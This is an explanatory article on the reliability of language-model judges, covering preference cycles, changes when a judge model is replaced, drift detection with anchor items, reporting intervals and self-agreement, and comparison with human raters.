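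The assumption that a true ranking exists matters more on contested questions, where forcing the verdicts into one order can hide a real conflict between standards. For example, a judge comparing the three responses about the father's car keys might apply a different standard from one call to the next.

| Standard | Share of calls | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 40% | A (hide the keys), B (involve the doctor), C (take no side) |
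| Honesty | 35% | B, C, A |
| Ease for the carer | 25% | C, A, B |

A beats B in 65% of calls, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 60%. One reasonable method is to remove the weakest preference, C over A, which leaves the ranking A, B, C even though A lost to C in 60% of their comparisons. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the same verdicts is also reasonable, but it puts B first because it follows the average win rates, which are 55% for B, 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C.

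Yu and colleagues treat contradictory verdicts as low-quality data, though they acknowledge that open-ended tasks have no universally accepted order of preference. If those verdicts reflect a conflict between safety and honesty, a judge trained on the filtered data may look more decisive only because its verdicts no longer show the conflict. Averaging the verdicts of a panel of judges can also hide a conflict. If one judge rates all financial advice unsafe and another rates most of it safe, the average matches neither judge's standard.

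For questions with an answer key, PGED's results suggest that removing cycles helps. For moral acceptability, separate rankings for safety, honesty and ease can diagnose a cycle and also provide the final result. The evaluator can combine them using openly chosen weights or, if nobody is willing to choose the weights, publish them separately.

When separate rankings are too expensive, the evaluator can at least build the overall ranking twice, once by removing cycles and once from average win rates. If the two orders match, the contradictions probably have little effect on the ranking. If they differ, as in this example, the evaluator can leave the affected positions undecided.

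## Checking what changes when the judge model is replaced

Changes in a series of scores reflect changes in the evaluated systems only if the judge stays the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had successive versions of Claude Sonnet mark the same 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The average rose by 45 points from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by 133 points with Sonnet 4.6. If a school plotted these averages on one line, its students' writing would appear to improve and then get much worse.

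### Why fixing the version only postpones the problem

An evaluator can avoid most silent updates by requesting a dated version of the model, but only until the provider withdraws that version. Anthropic's policy, published in *Model deprecations*, is to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model and requests to it fail. Anthropic has set November 30, 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Ayyagari's judges, on the platforms it runs itself. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also lists shutdown dates for dated versions.

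Researchers have lost access to judge models in the middle of a study. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark a second set in English. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one became unavailable on the platform before the comparison could be made.

Replacing the judge model can also force a change of settings. Anthropic's API version of October 21, 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature, and earlier API versions reject non-default temperatures for newer models. Someone who ran Sonnet 4.5 at temperature zero therefore cannot run its recommended replacement, Sonnet 5.5, at that setting, and any difference in scores could come from the model or the settings.

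Evaluators need to compare the old and new judges while both are still available, unless they run an open-weight judge, whose model files they can keep indefinitely.

### Three kinds of change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score for an item x as

score(x) = g(w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x) + … + b)

where each z is the judge's assessment of the item on one criterion, each w is the weight on that criterion, b is an offset, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. Replacing the model can change the offset, the weights or the function.

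| What changes | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The offset, so all scores shift | The average moves but the order stays the same | Recalibrate the old scores |
| The weights, so items change order | Pairs of items trade places more often than when one version is rerun | Rescore the old items, or keep the old judge |
| The function flattens, so scores collapse | Most items get the same score, although the written explanations still differ | Do not use the new judge with this prompt |

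An average can completely hide a change in ranking. Suppose a judge rates the three responses about the father's car keys on safety and honesty. The old version puts 75% of the weight on safety, and the new one puts 75% on honesty.

| Response | Safety | Honesty | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hide the keys) | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| B (involve the doctor) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C (take no side) | 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

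The average is 6.3 under both versions, but A has gone from joint first to last.

Recalibration means finding a formula that converts each old score to a score on the new scale. No such formula exists here, because A and B both had an old score of 7, but one now scores 5 and the other still scores 7. Zhang and Yang prove that, if the items are varied enough, an order-preserving conversion exists only when the new weights are proportional to the old ones. Otherwise the evaluator has to rescore the items.

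### Three replacements on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight judges on 348 research proposals. The proposals came from machine-learning conference submissions, and human reviewers had identified their flaws. Zhang and Yang kept the exact model files fixed and gave both versions in each pair the same text and prompt. They set aside 48 proposals as anchors, a fixed set for comparing versions, and used the other 300 to see what replacing the judge would do in practice.

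They measured agreement in order with Kendall's τ. Rerunning a single version shows how much of the disagreement is ordinary noise.

| Replacement | Average score | τ between versions | τ between reruns (old, new) | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Up 0.33 SD | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Down 0.11 SD | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Up 0.45 SD | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 | 59% |

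*SD = standard deviations of the scores.*

Newer judges were not consistently stricter, contrary to a common assumption. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than its predecessor, and Mistral's average also rose. Gemma 4 was stricter on the anchors, but on the other proposals the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. In later tests on the anchors, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more lenient than the smaller V4 Flash by 0.42.

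The worst failure doesn't show in Mistral's average. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. At most 7% could have scored higher, so tie-breaking would decide at least three-quarters of any top 30%. Selecting a random 30% would replace 70% of the old selection on average, not much more than the 59% that was actually replaced.

The new Mistral could still distinguish between proposals in writing. Its explanations were specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it listed more for flawed anchors than for clean ones. Changing the temperature did not help, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores. The same model's scores did not collapse when it judged code reviews. The failure therefore depended on the particular combination of model, prompt and task.

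Gemma's average score changed little because larger changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Compared with its predecessor, Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and the strongest third 0.43 higher.

Some of the turnover in the top 30% would have occurred without a version change. Rerunning the same Qwen version replaced 24% to 29% of its selection, so most of Qwen's 37% turnover could be noise. Zhang and Yang attribute 12 percentage points of turnover to the version change for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Adding the average noise to the Gemma and Mistral figures gives total turnover of about 52% and 34%, which does not match the table. Different samples or tie-breaking rules could explain the mismatch, and Mistral's many ties make its figure especially sensitive to the tie-breaking rule.

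Zhang and Yang also tested whether the newer versions simply knew more about the research. Giving both versions the same factual notes barely changed the gap between them. However, the notes covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers found, so fuller notes might have had more effect.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration works well when the main problem is a shift in the average. Sunkavalli recalibrated the judges using essays with human scores, which reduced the false 133-point decline to 0.1 points. In the worst case, the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed at a pass mark fell from 56% to 10%. The judges still disagreed about individual essays.

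Zhang and Yang found that a straight-line conversion fitted to 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three-quarters of Qwen's average gap, but even one fitted to 80 typically removed only a quarter of Gemma's. When they fitted Gemma's conversion to 24 anchors, it increased the gap on other proposals from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. The old Gemma had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to determine how to convert the rest of the scale.

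Even when fitted to the whole pool, a straight line removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. Some of this variation was noise that no conversion could remove, particularly for Qwen, whose changes on individual proposals repeated poorly. Gemma's changes repeated well, which is better evidence that it had reordered the proposals.

Recalibrating the old judge's scores without changing their order cannot change which proposals are in its top 30%, but it can bring the old and new judges closer on which proposals reach a pass mark. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two models gave different results for 33% of 220 proposals at a pass mark of 6. Recalibrating the GPT-5.4 scores reduced this to 19%.

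### An audit with about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on saved anchors before using it for anything important. With 48 anchors and two versions, running everything twice takes 192 calls. Their own tests of commercial models used three runs, or 288 calls.

1. Choose anchors from the task the judge will perform. Zhang and Yang used 12 clean proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones.
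2. Run both versions on every anchor at least twice, with the same prompt and, where possible, the same settings.
3. Check for collapse. If the new judge gives more than half the anchors the same score, or its average scores for clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, do not use it.
4. Check the order. Calculate τ between the versions and, to allow for ordinary noise, between reruns of each version. If agreement between versions is lower than both rerun figures, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
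5. Check the pass mark. If more than 10% of the anchors move from pass to fail or the reverse, recalibrate.

People may disagree about which anchors are flawed when a criterion is contested. Someone evaluating moral acceptability can fill the clean and flawed groups with cases that people on different sides judge the same way, and put disputed cases, such as the car keys, in the ordinary group. Then nobody has to settle the dispute to check for collapse. The disputed cases still need a separate check, because a new judge could get every clear case right and reverse the old judge's verdict on every disputed one.

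### Where the audit can mislead

Step 4, as written, would reject recalibration in cases where Zhang and Yang recommend it. They treat Qwen's change as mainly a shift in scores, but agreement between its two versions was lower than agreement between reruns of either version. The same was true of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the anchors, with a τ of 0.85 between versions and 0.89 and 0.92 between reruns. In their advance tests on commercial models, Zhang and Yang fixed thresholds only for the clean–flawed difference and the pass mark, so the order check has not been independently tested. An evaluator should also consider how much agreement drops, since a small drop matters less for an overall average than for choosing a top 30%.

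The collapse check has exceptions too. With the reworded prompt, the old Mistral gave 60% of the anchors the same score but separated clean from flawed proposals better than before. A judge that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" always gives at least half the items the same verdict, so the evaluator has to rely on the difference between the clean and flawed groups.

Small audits are least reliable near a threshold. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, six of the 48 anchors crossed the pass mark. If only four had crossed it, the rule would not have required recalibration, even though a third of the larger pool crossed it. The anchors also understated the shift in the average, which was 0.45 standard deviations for the anchors and 0.73 for the larger pool. Zhang and Yang suggest a minimum of about 24 anchors for a judge that is working normally, and a larger test when the result is close.

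Fewer items may be enough to detect a large shift in the average score. Sunkavalli found that scoring 20 essays with both versions of the judge was enough to detect four of five version changes, while the smallest change required about 100 essays. Comparing averages provides little information about whether the order of the items changed.

Zhang and Yang chose their thresholds by convention and wrote them into a formal rule after seeing results from the open-weight judges. Under this rule, both commercial pairs showed no collapse and required recalibration. Neither new judge had in fact collapsed, so these pairs did not test whether the rule would detect a new case of collapse.

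### Replacements that leave accuracy or rankings similar

A judge with the same accuracy as its predecessor may not be interchangeable with it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compares four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on sets of human-labelled judgments. After correction for the number of tests, only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B clearly improved accuracy, and only on two of the three pairwise sets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was clearly more accurate than the one before it, and the differences were at most 2.2 percentage points.

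The MiniMax releases may still not be interchangeable. The statistical test compares how many verdicts changed from wrong to right with how many changed from right to wrong. If 50 verdicts changed in each direction, accuracy would be identical and the test would detect no difference, although 100 verdicts had changed. The paper uses "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" to mean that accuracy alone cannot show why a measured preference changed after a judge was replaced.

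Newer releases also remained sensitive to response order. Swapping the order of the responses changed 14.7% of verdicts from MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release, which is the top of the 11.7% to 14.7% range across the four releases.

Ayyagari compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 as judges of identical answers. The average MT-Bench score fell from 8.33 to 7.64, as scores also did for Sunkavalli's essays. On Arena-Hard, the two versions' rankings of ten systems had a τ of 0.78, so they ordered about five of the 45 pairs differently. Between reruns of the same version, τ averaged 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for Sonnet 4.6, or about two pairs ordered differently. The version change therefore reordered more pairs than a typical rerun, although τ was as low as 0.69 between two reruns of the same judge.

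Sonnet's agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro also fell between versions. The τ between the two judges' rankings was 0.64 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.42 for Sonnet 4.6. Some of these differences may come from the cut-off answers in the Arena-Hard data.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

When a product's scores fall, its developers need to know whether the product got worse or the judge changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tells the two apart using anchors, which are saved items with human labels. The judge rescores an anchor at regular intervals while scoring the product's new outputs. A change in the product cannot affect the anchors, so if their scores move, the judge has changed.

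Li tracks the anchors with a quantity that behaves like a gambler's winnings:

wealth = Π (1 + λ_i × (q₀ − g_i))

Here g_i is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, q₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ_i is a bet whose size depends only on earlier results. While the judge stays the same, each factor averages 1, so the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Five criteria with two possible directions each give ten such tests, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often the evaluator checks.

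Ordinary tests do not have this guarantee. When Li repeated a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams where nothing had changed.

A second alarm sounds when scores on the product's outputs fall. If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a chosen number of items after the product alarm, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge. If only the product alarm sounds, or the anchor alarm sounds after that limit, the rule attributes the change to the product.

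Li tested two real changes to the judge, using assistant replies and summaries. The first replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores slightly. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant replies and 50 of 60 on summaries. This was an easy test of attribution, because higher scores could not trigger the alarm for falling scores. The second, harder test kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant replies and all 120 on summaries.

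The anchor scores have to reveal a change in the judge before it sets off a false alarm about the product. In another test, Li simulated a much harsher judge but used only 50 anchors and rescored one after every 20 items. The method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on assistant replies. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five items, it made no such errors.

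The product may have got worse even when Li's rule identifies the judge as the problem. In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also got worse, and the rule is designed to attribute such cases to the judge. The developers would still have to evaluate the product again with a judge they trust.

The method also uses only average gaps, so it could miss a change of order. In the car keys example, the new judge moves A from joint first to last without changing the average, so neither alarm should go off. An evaluator can catch this by also comparing the order of the anchors. Li's approach has an advantage for contested criteria because the human labels do not need to be right. The test measures only whether the gap has changed since the start, so any fixed reference would do, including the old judge's own scores.

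### A fixed judge facing new cases

A judge that stays the same can also become less accurate when the cases change. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss of agreement with people "judge drift", whereas Li uses the phrase for a change in the judge itself. For example, a judge that handles advice about elderly drivers well may do badly when users start asking about teenagers, and the old anchors would not reveal the problem.

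| What changed | Scores on saved anchors | Judge's agreement with people on new items |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Usually move | May change |
| The evaluated system | Stay the same, apart from noise | Usually similar, unless its outputs are of a new kind |
| The cases | Stay the same, apart from noise | May fall |

Detecting the last of these requires fresh human labels. Kleinkop and colleagues tested judges on shopping-chatbot conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalization. They repeatedly revised the judge's prompt using recent human scores and abruptly changed the mix of cases partway through.

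Revising the scoring rubric reduced the judge's error, but it also fitted the judge to the cases it had seen. In one set of tests with GPT-5.4-nano, the revised prompt's typical error was 58% lower than the original prompt's before the cases changed, but 12% higher just after. After further revisions, it ended 25% lower. The tests supplied a human score for every case immediately, which few real services could do.

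The prompt is part of the judge, so revising the prompt also creates a new judge. A team that revises its prompt to handle new cases therefore needs to rescore its anchors after every revision. Otherwise, the revision will cause the same break in the score series that a new model would.

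## Reporting a judge's inconsistency

Suppose a company announces that its new assistant, X, is less harmful than Y because a judge preferred X's reply on 61% of prompts. Readers can't tell from this whether the judge would pick X again, whether X's reply always came first, or how many prompts produced no verdict. The company could report all of this on a one-page form.

### What readers need

The evaluator should record the model version and date during the run, because they may be impossible to recover later. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested one judge by a "latest" alias in its main runs and did not log which version answered. A stability test on the same day logged version 1.13.0 for all 2,250 replies, so the main runs probably used that version too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) sets a better example by presenting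 its leaderboard as a dated snapshot, with an identifier and access date for each closed-source judge and the standard deviation of repeated runs.

A report should state how many verdicts are missing and how they were handled. In Zhu's checklist test, the judge gave no usable output for 30 of the 210 science answers. With a pass mark of five claims, 92.8% of its pass-or-fail decisions on the other 180 were correct. Over all 210 answers, accuracy is 85.2% if unusable output counts as a fail verdict and 79.5% if it counts as an error.

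A flip rate needs a definition, and a cycle rate needs a denominator and the rate that coin flips would produce.

### The form, filled in

In this invented evaluation, the company drew 200 prompts at random from a pool of medical questions and family conflicts. Systems X, Y and Z answered each prompt once. The judge compared every pair of replies to a prompt and named the less harmful one, with no ties allowed.

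| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Arbiter 2, version of October 14, 2026, logged with every reply |
| Dates | November 3 and 4, 2026 |
| Prompt and settings | Full prompt attached; temperature 1; 2,000-token limit; reply caching off |
| Runs | Five in each order, which makes 2,000 calls for X against Y |
| Missing verdicts | 80 of 2,000 (4%): the judge refused all ten times on 8 prompts |
| Order of presentation | X won 60.6% when shown first (582 of 960) and 45.4% when shown second (436 of 960) |
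| Self-agreement | Flip rate 9.4% (95% interval 6.6% to 12.1%): the share of pairs of runs, within one order, that disagree |
| Unstable items | 36 of 192 prompts (19%) changed verdict within an order; another 22 (11%) changed only when the order changed |
| Cycles among X, Y and Z | 96 of 1,920 triads (5%), one triad per prompt per run; coin flips would give 25% |
| Previous judge version | X won 48.4% (186 of 384), with one run in each order; difference 4.6 points (95% interval −0.5 to 9.7) |
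| Result | X won 53.0% (1,018 of 1,920; 95% interval 47.0% to 59.1%) |

The form also includes the distribution of verdicts between X and Y.

| Verdicts over ten runs | Medical prompts | Family prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| X every time | 52 | 20 | 72 |
| Y every time | 18 | 44 | 62 |
| Whichever reply came first | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| X seven times, Y three | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Y seven times, X three | 8 | 8 | 16 |
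| Total | 96 | 96 | 192 |

*In the fourth row, X won four of five runs when shown first and three of five when shown second. In the fifth row, it won two and one.*

### How the conclusion changes

The company's 61% win rate for X came from a single run that always showed X's reply first. X won on 117 of 192 prompts, and the usual 95% interval, 54% to 68%, seems to rule out a tie. Averaging both orders reduces X's win rate to 53%, with an interval that includes 50%, so most of X's apparent lead came from showing its reply first.

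The claim would still be unsupported if the missing verdicts were included. X's share would be 54.9% if X had won all ten runs on each of the eight missing prompts, and 50.9% if Y had won them all. Cycles are too rare to be the main problem here. The previous version of the judge slightly favored Y, but the difference between versions could be due to chance.

The breakdown by topic is more informative than the average. X won 68% of verdicts on medical prompts (95% interval 60% to 76%) and 38% on family prompts (30% to 46%). If the company chose these two topics before seeing the results, it could fairly write that its judge preferred X's replies on medical questions and Y's on family conflicts, with no clear difference overall. If it found the split by trying many breakdowns, it should test the split on new prompts before making that claim. Either way, the result describes the judge's preferences,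 and calling X "less harmful" also requires evidence that the judge prefers less harmful replies.

### Intervals that keep an item's runs together

To calculate the interval for X's share, the evaluator first averages the ten verdicts on each prompt. If x_i is X's share on prompt i, x̄ is the average over prompts and N is the number of prompts, the standard error is

SE = √( Σ(x_i − x̄)² / (N(N − 1)) )

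and the 95% interval is x̄ ± 1.96 × SE. Here the standard error is 3.1 percentage points. The number of runs does not appear in the formula, because extra runs help only by making each x_i less noisy.

Treating the 1,920 verdicts as if they came from 1,920 different prompts would give a standard error of 1.1 points and an interval of 50.8% to 55.3%, which excludes 50% and would wrongly seem to confirm X's lead on prompts of this kind. The interval is too narrow because verdicts on the same prompt mostly repeat each other. On 134 of the 192 prompts, all ten verdicts were identical, so the last nine added almost no information about how the judge would treat other prompts. The 1,920 verdicts carry about as much information as 263 independent ones. If the judge never changed its verdict on a prompt, this mistake would make the interval from ten runs about a third of its proper width.

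Resampling gives nearly the same interval and also works for flip rates and cycle rates. The evaluator draws 192 prompts at random from the original 192, allowing repeats, and keeps all the verdicts on each drawn prompt together. The evaluator then recalculates the measure on 10,000 such samples and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Ayyagari recommends also redrawing the runs within each prompt. Doing so counts run-to-run noise twice, since the prompt averages already contain it, but in this example it widens the interval by only about 1%.

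Sometimes the group to keep together when resampling is larger than one item. Zhu's test had 180 answers to only 13 questions, and answers to the same question shared a checklist, so Zhu resampled whole questions. When two systems answer the same prompts, the evaluator should also resample the difference between them. Ayyagari warns that checking whether the two systems' separate intervals overlap finds too many ties, because it ignores the shared prompts. Checking whether each system beats a common baseline finds too few ties. Systems that beat the baseline on 80% and 78% of prompts are both well above 50%, but may be indistinguishable from each other.

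If no verdict changes in any run, resampling gives a misleading interval of zero width. An exact binomial bound avoids this. With no changes on 102 independent items, the true share of items whose verdicts would change could still be as high as 2.9%, at 95% confidence.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends stating which kinds of randomness an interval represents. In the invented evaluation, the interval for X's share is about 52% to 54% if the prompts stay fixed and only the runs vary. The judge therefore leans slightly toward X on these prompts, but the company cannot extend that finding to the larger pool.

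Neither interval accounts for a judge's systematic errors. In one of Fiedler's tests, judges marked answers to biology questions that had an answer key. Mistral Large's verdicts put Gemma 3 behind Qwen 2.5 by 12.7 points, with an interval of 7.9 to 17.3, but Gemma was 4.8 points ahead according to the answer key.

### Published proposals

Researchers have proposed several reporting standards, which differ mainly in whether they target noise, bias or the test material.

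| Proposal | Repeated runs | Both answer orders | Known right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari, eight points | At least five | Not listed | Not needed |
| Zhu, four lines | Not listed | Not applicable to single answers | Needed for two lines |
| Fiedler, seven items | State whether the interval covers them | Not listed | Needed for the judge's error rates |
| Usami and colleagues, datasheet | Not listed | Required | Built into the test material |

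Ayyagari's protocol is the closest to the form above. It includes five runs and a "stability profile", which gives the share of items whose results ever changed and the flip rate on those items. Ayyagari also recommends publishing every run's scores, preventing caching, and using at least two judges from different model families. None of the protocol's eight points requires varying the order of the answers, so someone could follow them all and still show X first every time.

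Zhu proposes four lines for any disclosure about a deployed judge:

1. Describe the items wherever a reliability coefficient appears, including how much their scores vary.
2. Put the same coefficient for the correct labels beside it.
3. Do not present a "dependability index" as if it were accuracy.
4. Report how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, overall and for each line of the checklist.

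The third line refers to an index that compares how far true scores and observed scores lie from a pass mark. For Zhu's judge, the index ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 across four pass marks, although 90% to 96% of the judge's decisions were correct. Even error-free marking scored only 0.54 to 0.68. The fourth line is the most useful for improving a judge. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of claims that were absent but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors.

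When there are no agreed labels for the second and fourth lines, Zhu's alternative is to vary the wording of the judge's instructions and measure how much the scores change. Ayyagari recommends repeating one prompt, which would not show the effect of wording. An evaluator who has to choose between these tests should repeat one prompt if the wording is final, and vary the wording if other people will write their own instructions.

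Fiedler's checklist mostly concerns results corrected against human labels. Its most general recommendation is to weaken the claim when the diagnostics look bad, instead of picking whichever estimate looks best.

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) propose a datasheet for the judge. The title refers to the signal a light sensor gives in total darkness. To measure the equivalent in a judge, they give it two empty or identical answers and count how often it still names a winner. This test suits contested criteria, because people who disagree about harm can agree that a reply is no more harmful than an exact copy of itself. The test requires a prompt that allows ties, so the company in the example would have to change its prompt.

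The datasheet also covers pairs that differ in wording but contain the same required points. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and its preferences break down as

share of calls that name a winner = S + P + O/2

where S is the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer both times, P is the share on which it picks the same position both times, and O is the share on which it picks a winner in one order only. A high S means that the judge responds to wording, while a high P means that it responds to position. Finally, Usami and colleagues built answers containing from none to all five of a task's required points, to find the smallest difference the judge can detect. With Qwen2.5-32B, a stricter instruction about when to call a tie eliminated false preferences between equally good answers, but it also turned some one-point differences into ties.

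The datasheet does not measure whether verdicts repeat, and none of the four proposals includes a cycle rate. The first version's published intervals treated calls as independent, although the calls came from only ten tasks. A later revision averages the two orders within each task and resamples tasks.

Official guidance is more general and sets no figures for self-agreement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a collaboration on AI testing between nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026 as a guide for outside evaluators. The guide recommends running several trials per item, as the budget allows, and keeping the judge's logs with its version, provider and settings. It also recommends reporting uncertainty and how the evaluator combined the trials. It mainly covers capability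 tests and excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, so it probably doesn't cover comparisons of harmfulness.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US agency NIST, announced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026, with a section on analyzing and reporting results. NIST favors regression models that estimate each item's difficulty along with each system's ability in a separate publication, AI 800-3. In many cases, these models measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

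### Whether to set pass marks

Any fixed limit for deciding whether a flip rate such as 9.4% is acceptable will be partly arbitrary, and results near the limit can fall on either side by chance. If an evaluator labels an item unstable when more than 20% of its runs depart from the usual verdict, an item whose true rate of departure is exactly 20% will get that label in about a third of ten-run tests.

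Usami and colleagues' revised tests include several such borderline cases. They certified a judge only if its false-preference rate on identical answers was clearly below 5% and its success rate on real differences was clearly above 75%. With a strict prompt, Qwen3.6 missed the second requirement because the lower end of its interval was 74.5%. With a neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b named a winner for 2 of 102 identical pairs (2%), but it missed the first requirement because the upper end of its interval was 6%. Usami and colleagues rightly say that these judges failed to meet a standard of evidence, not that they are useless. A pass can also be misleading, as with another judge that passed both tests on 485 tasks but, with the strict prompt, agreed with the benchmark's labels on only 38% of comparisons about following precise instructions.

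A limit is easier to defend when it is based on the decision the verdicts will inform. With a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-32B made 35 wrong choices and called one tie in 204 comparisons. With a strict prompt, it made 16 wrong choices, called 67 ties and gave one unusable reply. If an unusable reply is as bad as a wrong choice, the strict prompt is better only when a tie is less than about 27% as bad as a wrong choice. The strict prompt may therefore suit someone who can send ties to a human reviewer, but probably not someone who needs a winner every time.

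Fixed limits still help an evaluator decide when to stop and correct the test. Ayyagari set the main test to stop if more than 1% of verdicts in a run were unreadable. The evaluator should choose such limits before seeing the results and publish the underlying figures whether or not the judge passes. Fiedler treats measures of judge quality as "warning signals rather than acceptance criteria", and it is sensible to read a flip rate the same way. Dalerci and colleagues recommend ranking models in broad tiers, because their judge's intervals were about as wide as the typical gap between neighboring models.

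### Paying for repeats

Five runs cost five times as much as one. Ayyagari considers this negligible compared with the cost of training the models on a leaderboard, but acknowledges that it matters to someone testing hundreds of prompt variations and spending most of their budget on judging.

Evaluators usually don't need to repeat every comparison. The company in the example could run all 200 prompts once in each order, then repeat only a random 50 until they had five runs per order. This would take 800 calls instead of 2,000. The interval for X's share would widen only from about ±6.0 to ±6.3 points. The interval for the flip rate would widen more, to about 4% to 15%, but that is enough to tell an inconsistent judge from a nearly perfect one. The 50 prompts must be a random sample, since choosing the closest comparisons would exaggerate the flip rate.

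The company would do better to spend the savings on new prompts. Even unlimited runs on the original 192 prompts would narrow the interval for X's share by only about 1%. If X's three-point lead is real, the company would need about 770 prompts for the interval to exclude 50%.

A very small consistency check can be too imprecise to help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judge Luna assessed 82 cases twice and gave the same verdict on 71. Even if the cases were independent, the true rate of disagreement between runs could be from about 8% to 22%.

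### Publishing the split on contested criteria

One of the family prompts in the invented evaluation is about the father's car keys. X recommends hiding the keys, and Y advises against deceiving him. The judge preferred X in seven of ten runs. If the company published only majority verdicts, this prompt would count for X as much as a medical question on which Y recommended a dangerous dose and X won all ten runs. Over the whole test, X won the majority of runs on 92 prompts and Y on 78, with 22 evenly split. These totals don't show that 36 of the 170 majorities were only seven to three.

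When a question has an answer key, the majority verdict can be checked against it, and the minority verdicts are often just errors. The car keys question has no answer key. The three verdicts for Y may be noise, or they may come from runs in which the judge gave more weight to honesty. Publishing the counts with the judge's explanations lets readers investigate which is more likely, and lets those who care more about honesty than safety see which results depend on how the judge weighed the two.

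The company should publish separate counts for each order. Otherwise, the 22 prompts on which the judge always picked the first reply would look like evenly balanced moral questions. If the judge returns a probability, the evaluator can publish that too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, every verdict that changed between five passes had an average probability within 0.1 of one half, so readers could have identified the fragile verdicts from the probabilities alone.

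A seven-to-three split describes how one model responds to one prompt, and rewording the prompt could change it. It does not mean that 70% of people would choose X. Nor does it measure how serious the disagreement is, since a judge can be evenly split between two nearly identical replies. The company should therefore publish the replies too, so that readers can see whether a split verdict reflects a real moral choice or a trivial difference in wording.

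## Comparing the judge with human raters

Suppose a judge and a human rater usually give the same verdict on which of two replies is less harmful. The judge departs from that verdict in 15% of runs, and the person would depart from it 20% of the time. If the departures are independent, one verdict from each will match 71% of the time:

(0.85 × 0.80) + (0.15 × 0.20) = 0.71

An evaluator who collected one verdict from each would see 29% disagreement, although the two never differ in their usual verdict.

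### How noise limits agreement

On items where their usual verdicts differ, the same noise makes single verdicts match 29% of the time. If s is the share of items on which the usual verdicts match, then

agreement = 0.29 + 0.42 × s

Observed agreement of 60% would therefore mean that the usual verdicts match on about 74% of items.

The factor 0.42 depends on how often each rater agrees with itself. The judge gives the same verdict on 74.5% of repeats and the person on 68%. Chance agreement is 50% if both verdicts are equally common, so the chance-corrected figures are 0.49 for the judge and 0.36 for the person. The factor is the square root of their product, √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42.

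Average rates can give the wrong limit if some items are harder than others. Suppose that neither rater departs from the usual verdict on half the items, and that on the other half the judge departs 30% of the time and the person 40%. The averages are still 15% and 20%, but single verdicts match 77% of the time. If the judge departs only on one half and the person only on the other, at the same rates, they match 65% of the time. An evaluator needs repeated verdicts from both raters on the same items to know which limit applies.

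### Spearman's formula for scores

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the equivalent relation for numerical measurements. Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, introduced what is now called the correction for attenuation:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(R_judge × R_human)

where each R is a reliability, the share of variance in the scores that would repeat. If the judge's reliability is 0.81 and the human rater's is 0.49, the square root is 0.63. Even a perfect underlying correlation would show up as 0.63, and an observed correlation of 0.45 implies an underlying one of 0.45 / 0.63 = 0.71.

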